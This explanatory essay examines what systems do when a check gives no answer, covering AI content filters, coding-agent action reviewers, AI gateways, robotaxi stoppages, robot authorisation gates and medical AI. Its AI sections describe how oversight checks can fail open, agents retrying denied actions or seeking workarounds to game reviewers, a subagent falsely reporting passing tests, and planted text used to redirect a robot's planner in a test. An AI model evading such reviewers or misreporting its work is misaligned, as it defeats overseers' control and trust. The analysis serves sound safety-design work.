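The argument also doesn't count against leaving something out. Amazon's customers could have bought products without seeing a delivery time. If the web servers had failed open and left it blank, the outage would have been limited to one missing line on the page.

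### When every health check fails

Load balancers spread requests across a group of servers. They regularly send each server a test request, called a health check, and stop using servers that fail it. But AWS's *Health checks for your target groups* explains that if every server fails the check, the load balancer fails open and sends traffic to all of them.

One reason to keep sending requests when every server fails its health check is that the check is more likely to be at fault than all the servers. Suppose each of ten servers has a 1% chance of being down, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are down is one in 100 billion billion, so even a health check mistake that happens once in 10,000 days is far more likely. The servers could also share a real fault, such as a broken database. Sending them requests then does little harm, because those requests would have failed anyway.

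Overload is another reason. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* describes three servers, one of which fails its check because it has too much work. Each of the other two then gets 50% more work and may fail as well. If they do, sending traffic to all three again at least spreads the load as widely as possible.

The rule doesn't help when a faulty check removes only some of the servers. During AWS's October 2025 outage, health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, so working equipment alternated between failing and passing. Software automatically took capacity out of service, leaving some applications without enough. Engineers fixed this by turning off the automatic removal. AWS then planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, which would also cover partial failures.

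The same reasoning could help a host system recognise a broken AI guard. When a bot filter that normally blocks 2% of visitors suddenly blocks all of them, the filter may well be at fault. But a large attack can make nearly all traffic malicious, and Cloudflare's engineers did suspect one at first. Failing open is also riskier for a guard than for a load balancer, because a harmful request that gets past a guard can succeed, while a request sent to a dead server just fails. A sudden jump in the block rate is therefore a good reason to alert someone and switch to an older version of the filter, but a weaker reason to let everything through.

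## What do AI services do when their own safety checks give no answer?

AI services differ in what they do when a safety check fails. If the content filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fails, the service returns the model's answer unchecked. If the reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex fails, the coding agent can't carry out the action that needed review. One likely reason for the difference is that a program can still discard an unchecked answer after receiving it, but an agent's command may do damage that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

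### Azure's unfiltered answers

Businesses use Azure OpenAI to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Its content filter, a set of classification models, checks each prompt and answer for harmful content. When the filter blocks a prompt, the business's program receives error code 400. When the filter is down or too slow, the program still receives the answer, with code 200, which means success.

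When Microsoft's content filter fails, a request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* in April 2026. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same behaviour in October 2024. The only sign of the failure is an error object inside the response, with the message "The contents are not filtered". A hurried programmer could think this means the content passed the filter, because the filter also reports `"filtered": false` when it has run and found nothing to block.

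Programmers can also look for the error in the wrong field. The 2024 documentation puts it in `content_filter_result`, and the 2026 documentation puts it in `content_filter_results`. The forum post *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025) describes a blocklist for a Cantonese term that the standard filter missed. The list worked on prompts, but an answer containing the term arrived unfiltered. The error was in the singular field, and the plural field was present but empty. A program that checked only the plural field would have treated the answer as checked. One reply suggested double-checking the blocklist's pattern, which couldn't have helped because the filter never examined the answer.

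Microsoft now advises developers to check for the error object. A stricter program would require evidence that the filter ran. Many versions of the service return results for each category of content, so the program could withhold any answer that lacks them.

Microsoft's approach lets each developer decide whether to show an unfiltered answer, but if a developer doesn't know about the error object, their program fails open by accident. Checking is also harder if the program streams the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it, because the user may have read part of it before the program detects that the filter didn't run.

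### A missing verdict in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. By 24 November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so its failure policy affects many users. Most file reads and ordinary project edits skip the classifier, so the agent can continue with those when the classifier is down.

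In many Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's server reviews an action as part of the same request that produced it. If the server doesn't review the session at all, for instance because a company's gateway strips out the request for review, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier instead. But if the server reviews the session but gives no verdict on an action, or gives one that Claude Code can't read, Claude Code denies the action.

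Claude Code's classifier requests can fail too. Anthropic's error reference, as of 28 November 2026, lists rate limits, overload, server errors, timeouts and failed connections among the causes. The action doesn't run in any of these cases, but Claude receives the error and usually retries automatically.

The policy is different when a conversation is too long for the classifier request and Claude Code can't shorten it. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user to approve or deny the action. In an unattended run, there is usually nobody to ask, so Claude Code doesn't take the action.

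Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, failing closed caused trouble when a login token expired. Every classifier request failed, so auto mode denied every action that needed a check until something refreshed the token. This was a spurious trip, since the actions may all have been harmless. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries once.

### Why a subagent's report gets through

Claude can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a helper that works on its own and reports back. The classifier checks the task before the subagent starts, then applies the usual rules to each of the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable for this last review, Anthropic's Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

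Blocking would achieve less here because the subagent has already acted. Withholding its report undoes none of those actions and may waste an hour of good work. The report is only text, so it can do harm only if someone acts on it. Although the check on the report fails open, any risky command the main agent issues in response needs its own review. That review fails closed, so Claude Code will deny the command if the classifier is still down.

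Claude Code also delivers the report when the classifier finds a problem, with a security warning at the top. The final review was never meant to withhold anything, and it would be odd to withhold a report because the classifier gave no verdict when reports are delivered even after it finds a problem.

The note still depends on the main agent taking it seriously. If the report falsely states that all the tests passed, the main agent might repeat this to the user, and no later check would catch it because the classifier doesn't review what the agent tells the user.

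### Timeouts and denials in Codex

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. If a command needs to go outside the sandbox, a feature called Auto-review can send the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.

Codex blocks an action if its reviewer times out. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* stated in May 2026 that Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, "but the action still does not run". Codex also blocks the action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, run the review or read the reply, but its hooks fail open.

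Reporting a timeout separately from a denial matters because the agent should respond differently to each. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, after a denial Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. An agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might abandon a good plan or warn its user about a harmless command, and one that made the opposite mistake would keep trying the denied action.

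Codex and Claude Code both used to present a safety check that gave no answer as a denial. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a reviewer timeout in Codex looked the same as a policy denial until a fix in April 2026. In Claude Code, a separate safety check can refuse the classifier's own request because of something earlier in the conversation. Before version 2.1.225, Claude then received the same message as when the classifier blocked an action. Anthropic has since changed the message to explain that the action hasn't been judged unsafe and that Claude should move on to other tasks. Retrying wouldn't help, because the same conversation would trigger the same refusal.

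### What a reviewer outage would stop

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

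If the reviewer had been down throughout, failing closed would have blocked 713 actions that it would have approved and 7 that it would have denied, or about 102 acceptable actions for each bad one. Under the cost rule, failing open is cheaper if a bad action costs on average less than 102 times as much as blocking a good one. If each blocked action wastes $2 of a programmer's time, the break-even point is about $204. Leaking a customer database would cost far more, while overwriting a backed-up file might cost less.

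This treats all seven denied actions as harmful, which is probably too pessimistic. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on actions that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If those users were right, the reviewer wrongly denies about 0.9% of good actions, or six or seven out of 720, so nearly all the denials in the snapshot could be mistakes. If only one of the seven was harmful, failing open would do less harm overall unless that one action did more than 719 times as much harm as a needless block. But users sometimes approve commands they don't understand, so their approvals don't prove the actions were safe.

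An outage would block about 7% of actions, but it could stall far more than 7% of tasks. If 7.2% of actions need review and they are spread evenly, a task with 10 actions has a 53% chance of including at least one, and a task with 50 actions has a 98% chance. Real tasks probably vary more, with some needing the network constantly and others never, so the share of stalled tasks would be lower.

Asking the user instead would have interrupted them 720 times in the snapshot, compared with 3 times when the reviewer was working. A user might tolerate that for half an hour in the afternoon, but an agent running overnight would have to wait until someone woke up to answer.

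### Limits on repeated denials

An agent could keep trying indefinitely after repeated denials, so both products set limits. A turn is the agent's work in response to one user message.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user about further actions | Codex ends the turn with a warning |

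Three denials in a row are very unlikely to be bad luck. At the denial rate of about 1% in OpenAI's snapshot, three independent reviews would all end in denial about once in a million times. Usually the denials share a cause. Either the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do, or the reviewer lacks information. Anthropic considers missing information about the user's infrastructure the usual cause. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, recommends fixing frequent stops by widening the sandbox, not by making the reviewer more lenient. With a wider sandbox, an outage would also block fewer actions, but nobody would review the newly allowed ones. Trębacz and colleagues say the limit is meant to discourage Codex from trying to game the reviewer.

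The overall limits work differently over a long session. If Claude Code's classifier blocked 1% of what it reviewed, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 2,000 reviews, even if nothing was wrong. Codex counts only the last 50 reviews, so occasional denials don't accumulate, and the reviewer has to deny 10 of those 50 to reach the limit.

When the server is responsible for the review, Anthropic's Claude Code applies a separate limit to missing verdicts and stops the turn after ten responses in a row without one. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action but never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep requesting actions and being denied throughout an outage.

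When Claude is running unattended and reaches the limit on denials, it keeps working without the blocked action. If it reaches the limit on missing verdicts, the run ends with an error. This is sensible because an agent can often find another route after a denial, but any route that needs the server's review will fail while the server isn't giving verdicts.

Users can override some decisions. In Codex, the `/approve` command lets a user retry a denied action once. The retry still goes through the reviewer, so the override does not help while the reviewer is down. A Claude Code user can leave auto mode and approve each action personally.

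### The defaults in AI gateways

Many companies connect their applications to models through an AI gateway, a program that forwards requests and can run safety checks from several vendors on them. A single setting often determines what the gateway does when a check gives no answer.

LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes one such setting in that widely used gateway, which has another for a check called PromptGuard. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* covers a rival gateway. The table also includes checks from Fiddler, Mend and Acteon.

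| Check | Setting | Default if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil Guard in LiteLLM | `unreachable_fallback` | Block |
| PromptGuard in LiteLLM | `block_on_error` | Block |
| Azure Content Safety in WSO2 | `Passthrough On Error` | Return an error |
| Acteon | `fail_open` | Block |
| Fiddler, service unreachable | `unreachable_fallback` | Block |
| Fiddler, internal check fails | `failure_mode` | Proceed |
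| Mend | `raise_guardrail_errors` | Proceed and mark the failure |

Most of these block by default, including WSO2's gateway when it calls Azure Content Safety. Microsoft's own model platform has a filter that fails open, and Microsoft stated in November 2025 that Azure Content Safety powers that filter too. The same technology can therefore fail open or closed, depending on how a company connects to it.

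Fiddler's two defaults could mislead a careful operator. Someone who tests the check by cutting its network connection will see requests blocked and may conclude that it fails closed, but requests will go through if a detector inside the service times out. Fiddler also warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 silently ignore the `fail_on_error` setting.

A change proposed to LiteLLM in December 2025 lets operators choose whether timeouts and network errors block requests, but always blocks on errors 401 and 403, which usually mean a missing or invalid credential. Timeouts are usually temporary, but a wrong key fails on every request until someone replaces it, so failing open would silently disable the check. Blocking means that an expired key can stop the whole application, as the expired token did in Claude Code, but somebody will notice the problem.

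Developers who write their own checks also have to build in a policy for when a check gives no answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, as of 25 November 2026, says that applications made with its developer tools don't automatically get Codex's reviewer. Its sample code asks a model whether a user wants help with maths homework, and blocks the request only if the answer is exactly `true`. If the model returns no answer, the comparison is false and the request goes ahead. This hardly matters for homework, but a developer could easily copy the pattern into a more important check. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable.

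### Whether a failed reviewer should let actions pass

The best argument for letting actions pass is that people disable safeguards that interrupt them too often. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who grew frustrated with approval prompts and switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`. A reviewer that often fails closed could lead people to do the same, much as plant operators bypass protection that trips too often. A person who turns off the sandbox in frustration may leave it off for months, which would be worse than a few unreviewed actions.

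But that evidence concerns prompts that arrive every few minutes. An outage of twenty minutes a month is much less irritating, so the argument is strong only for a reviewer that fails often.

Acteon argues for blocking because operators who turn on a safety check expect that unchecked actions won't run. It offers no survey to support this, but it is hard to imagine a user turning on automatic review and expecting actions to be approved when the server is slow.

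The risk of failing open also depends on which actions the reviewer checks. Codex's reviewer checks only actions that the sandbox would otherwise block or that need approval for another reason. If it failed open, a server outage would effectively disable the sandbox for any agent that asked to leave it. These requests are also riskier than the agent's average action, so the low rate of harm across all 10,000 actions understates their risk.

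Blocking is also less disruptive for an agent than for a customer at a checkout. An agent can wait thirty seconds and try again, and most brief failures will be over by then. An outage that lasts for hours is more disruptive, but by then a person can usually take over the approvals. So failing closed with a few retries seems the better default for coding agents. The case for failing closed is weaker for a text filter on a product for adults, because a user is waiting and the model has itself been trained to avoid harmful answers.

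A coding agent could also fail stale by reusing approvals from before the outage. If the reviewer approved `python build.py` in the morning, the host system could allow the same command in the afternoon. But the command may do something different if anyone has edited `build.py` since then, so the host system would have to compare the command, the script, and any other files the script runs with the versions that were approved.

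## When is stopping a vehicle or robot itself dangerous?

Unlike a coding agent, which can usually wait for an approval without hurting anyone, a car often can't stop safely. Other traffic may hit it, it may block an ambulance, or its passengers may have to get out on a fast road. Whether it can stop safely depends on where it is and how much of it still works.

### The minimal risk condition

After a serious fault, a car should reach what vehicle engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, the automated system drives, but a person must be ready to take over and stop the car if necessary. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach the condition by itself.

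When the system detects a fault or leaves the conditions it can handle, it chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out and gets help. In one SAE example, a driverless car in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance.

The right manoeuvre depends on the road and the fault. In its definition *Minimal risk condition*, the British standards body BSI says a car with a minor sensor fault may pull off a highway onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might have to stop immediately. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

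Even a simple stop takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must turn on its hazard lights and slow to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 108 km/h needs 7.5 seconds and about 110 metres to stop. The brakes, the steering and some of the sensors have to keep working throughout, so they have to be fail-operational.

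If a fault completely disables the automated system, a separate function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy, to distinguish it from a stop that the automated system performs.

### Whether a stop in traffic counts

Under J3016, a Level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path, even in a lane full of traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in a post for Stanford CIS (2022) that this makes the definition circular. If the condition is whatever state a system can reach, any system that reliably stops will achieve it, including one that always stops in its lane.

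Smith proposes separating the attainable condition, the best the system can do at the time, from the expected condition, the best a working system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a working system could not steer the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both conditions. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder. Smith counts this shortfall as a failure of the automated system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

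Smith concedes that the line between the system and the vehicle is hard to draw, because a brake actuator could belong to either. But without one, a company can truthfully report that its cars reached a minimal risk condition even though they were blocking a junction. A draft UN regulation on automated driving, which uses the term "mitigated risk condition", had the same gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment submitted in April 2026, points out that the draft's reporting rule covers a failure to reach the condition but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the draft doesn't define.

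### The car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is usually better than staying in a lane. But in this case, according to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned, the system had misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved off without detecting the person under the car. The rule from the payment examples applies here too. Suppose that staying in the lane until help arrives carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and that moving with someone trapped underneath is certain to cause one. The car should then stay where it is if the chance that someone is trapped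 is above 1 in 1,000. That chance is well below the threshold after a flat tyre and far above it after a collision with a pedestrian.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. However, a car that stays stopped after a harmless bump may block a lane unnecessarily. A remote worker who can see under and around the car could release it sooner, but few cameras cover those areas.

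### Emergency braking and the driver

Stopping is rarely the best response to a fault in a driver-assistance feature, because a person is already driving. In J3016's example, a camera fault prevents a steering feature from detecting lane markings. The feature displays a message and disengages, and the driver has to resume steering at once.

Automatic emergency braking intervenes only when a crash is close. If mud covers its camera, it typically switches off and warns the driver, who still has ordinary brakes. This fail-open design is sensible because a car that stopped on the motorway whenever a sensor got dirty would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

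The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in May 2024, requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and to light a warning if it can no longer meet the standard. It doesn't require the car to stop. The standard also includes tests for needless braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. As issued, it applies to most new cars and light trucks from September 2029, but a carmakers' trade group challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in the countries that apply it, also requires a warning when the system fails.

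The warning makes the driver a usable fallback. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel while Uber's software drove. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to act. But the operator had been looking at a phone, and no alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact.

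The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to around 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber reasonably worried that needless braking could cause a rear-end crash, but the delay gave the operator one second to prevent a collision without any warning of the danger. Uber later removed the delay and left Volvo's braking system on.

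### San Francisco without traffic lights

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but a remote worker can advise it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a Waymo car in a difficult situation contacts a remote team, who don't take control of it.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) said in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the car waits until someone answers.

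Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and for hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above normal and the answers slowed, so some cars stopped at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the company directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

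Waymo's filing lists 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Several accounts treat the number of stops as a number of cars and describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo says some stops were unrelated to dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes.

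Even so, the county's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's line for emergency services was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

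The remote check was a guard that failed closed, and in a blackout many cars need it at once. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 helped San Francisco and each request took 30 seconds, so they could answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each reached a dark signal every two minutes and requested help half the time, they would send 200 requests a minute at first. The queue would grow until only 560 cars were moving and about 240 were standing still at any moment. If the cars requested help only a quarter of the time, the operators could keep up, and about 47 cars would be standing still.

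The request rates in this example are invented, but they show why Waymo's main remedy makes sense. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. Marking an area moves the policy towards failing open, because cars will cross more junctions without a person's confirmation. Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't separate out the crossings that a remote worker confirmed, so it is weaker evidence about crossings made without confirmation.

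A deadline would help with other causes. If no answer came within a minute, the car could turn into a side street and park, provided that was safe. That would clear the junction even if the question was still unresolved.

Experts mostly blamed planning. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have lengthened the delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. It also noted that if the blackout had cut off wireless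 communications, the cars could not have received any remote help.

### When a whole fleet stops

Drivers can usually get around one stopped car, and the company can send someone to move it. When many cars stop at once, the detours fill up, and the cars all need the same remote workers and tow trucks. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

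Stalled cars can obstruct an ambulance even when they close only a small share of a district's streets. In a district with 1,000 blocks, one stalled car that closes its block has a 2% chance of obstructing a 20-block route. If 50 cars each close a different block at random, the chance is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the alternative routes are likely to be obstructed too. The real risk could be lower because stalled cars rarely close a street completely, or higher because they stop more often at busy junctions than on quiet streets.

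The risks to individual cars in a fleet aren't independent, because the cars share software, remote staff and often surroundings. In reliability terms, the fleet has a high beta factor, meaning that a large share of failures have a common cause. A company could test each car's stopping behaviour separately, find it acceptable every time, and still be unprepared for a hundred cars stopping at once.

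On 31 March 2026, robotaxis in Wuhan, China, stopped on roads where stopping was especially dangerous. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that vehicles from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number of stopped vehicles at 100 or more. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports.

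Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos showing that other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but according to GDN Online some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. An unlocked door is a good safe state at a kerb, but on an elevated road passengers must either stay in a car that might be hit or step out into moving traffic.

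The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which could mean anything from a bad software update to a lost connection. The remedy depends on the cause. More remote workers might have helped in San Francisco, but they would be no use if the cars couldn't receive instructions.

Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities responded by suspending new robotaxi licences, stopping companies from adding cars to their fleets and calling for a review.

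California allowed Waymo to expand after reviewing its plans for major disruptions. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), its staff asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during such events. Waymo described its response teams and rider communications, and staff approved its updated safety plan in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks, but staff found this outside the scope of their review, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. Waymo had argued in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking, which is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

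A state law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds, KQED reports. This should help emergency workers report a stopped car, but the operator still needs a way to move it.

Later stoppages in San Francisco had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood submitted a letter of inquiry about the breakdown, KQED reports. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) described traffic jams that began when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm. Better handling of dark signals wouldn't have prevented either event. A company can limit the consequences of stoppages whose causes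 it didn't foresee, for example by pausing new trips as soon as an unusual number of cars in one area have stopped.

### Robots that need an emergency action

A delivery robot that halts in a hospital corridor is usually less dangerous than a car that halts on a bridge, but it may be blocking a fire exit. A robot arm that freezes may be pressing on someone's hand. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a design that blocks ordinary actions when authorisation fails but can leave a few emergency actions available.

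In this design, a language model plans the robot's actions but cannot approve them. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. One gate checks each proposed action against the mission, and a separate gate checks whether it is physically safe. Both must approve before the robot moves. The authorisation gate rejects ordinary actions if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a field is missing or the checking software fails. If the gate crashes, the controller must never carry out the model's raw command.

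A robot could get stuck in a dangerous position, so the operator may authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling for human help. A separate policy limits each action to particular circumstances.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the ordinary gate in 240 trials that used planted text, such as a fake notice, to try to change the mission. The language models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 of them, and the gate rejected all 109. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions. The researchers used a software prototype without a physical robot or full simulator, and they didn't report testing the emergency actions.

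An early error shows why those actions need careful limits. A mission's signed policy allowed the robot to return to base but omitted the condition that its battery be low, so the gate approved a proposal to return when the battery wasn't low. An attacker could exploit a loosely written emergency rule similarly by faking an alarm that sends the robot home or keeps it from moving.

The emergency actions also depend on different parts of the robot. Returning to a safe position requires navigation, which may be the part that failed. Calling for help requires a connection. Releasing a gripper frees a trapped hand but drops what the robot is carrying. Cutting the motors stops a wheeled robot on a level floor, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person next to it.

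## What should happen when a medical AI returns no result?

When a medical AI returns no result, staff should treat the patient as someone the AI hasn't checked, and either repeat the test or get the answer from a person. But a missing result often looks like a negative one. For example, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan leaves the scan unmarked if it finds none, and a scan that the software never processed is also unmarked.

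Suppose 5% of head scans show bleeding and the software marks 90% of those. A scan that it processed and did not mark has about a 0.5% chance of showing a bleed, but one that it never processed still has a 5% chance. A doctor who mistakes an unprocessed scan for a clear one underestimates the risk by about a factor of ten.

A visible sign that the software ran lets clinicians tell whether it found nothing or failed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes such a sign in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The AI gave every mammogram (a breast X-ray) a risk score from 1 to 10, but marked suspicious areas only on those that scored 8 or higher, about 30% of the total. Most mammograms therefore had no marks, but a missing score meant that the AI hadn't processed the image. If the screen had shown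 only the marks, a crash could have gone unnoticed, as has happened with clinical alerts.

### Sorting patients and diagnosing them

When an AI that only reorders a radiologist's list stops completely, urgent patients wait longer. If twenty scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read, a patient with a bleed who arrives last waits about two hours instead of a few minutes.

A partial failure can be worse than a total one. If the AI skips one scan but keeps flagging others, every flagged scan goes ahead of the skipped one, including those that arrive later. Radiologists who trust the flags may also leave the unflagged scans until the end of the day. An unscored scan should therefore have its own label and a place near the top of the list.

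In the MASAI trial, the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Swedish screening normally uses double reading, in which two radiologists check every image. In the AI group, images that the AI scored 10 still had two readers, and the rest had one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that software failures left 342 of the group's 53,052 examinations (about 0.6%) without an AI analysis. These went to standard double reading, which took some extra radiologist time but gave the women the same scrutiny they would have had before the AI. If the host system had replaced each missing score with a low default, these women would have had one reader and no AI.

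If an AI that diagnoses patients by itself returns nothing and nobody notices, the patient goes home untested.

### Unreadable photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Photographs can reveal the damage, and in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI called IDx-DR to detect it. IDx-DR was the first AI the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

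*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care practices, where staff with four hours' training photographed patients' eyes. The system could return three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient quality. If it rejected the photographs, the operator could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make three more.

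About 12% of participants needed only a retake without drops, while 24% needed the drops. Most people who needed drops had usable photographs on the next attempt, so changing the conditions helped more than just trying again. Photographs can be retaken this way only while the patient is still in the clinic, so it matters that IDx-DR checks image quality within seconds.

After all the retries, 33 of the 852 participants with a reference diagnosis from experts still had unreadable photographs. Ten of the 33 had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues left all 33 out of their main accuracy figures and accounted for them only in a separate measure, the share of participants who received a diagnosis from the system, which was 96.1%.

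The table shows how much this choice matters. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The figures come from the trial's raw counts, so they differ slightly from its published, adjusted results of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

| Treatment of the 33 unreadable cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
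|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as "not detected" | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Referred to a specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |

If a clinic treats "insufficient quality" as a negative result, sensitivity falls below the trial's goal of 85%. If it refers all 33 people with that result, it finds the ten who have the disease but also books appointments for 23 who don't. Some of those 23 appointments may still be useful, because cataracts are a common cause of unreadable photographs. The trial's worst-case calculation for missing data covered only 40 other participants, who had no reference diagnosis.

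### The price of referring everyone

A cautious default protects patients, but it takes up more of specialists' time and requires more patient travel the more often the AI rejects a photograph. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used an eye-screening AI. With limited resources, these clinics had trouble taking photographs that met the AI's quality threshold. Thailand then had about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million patients.

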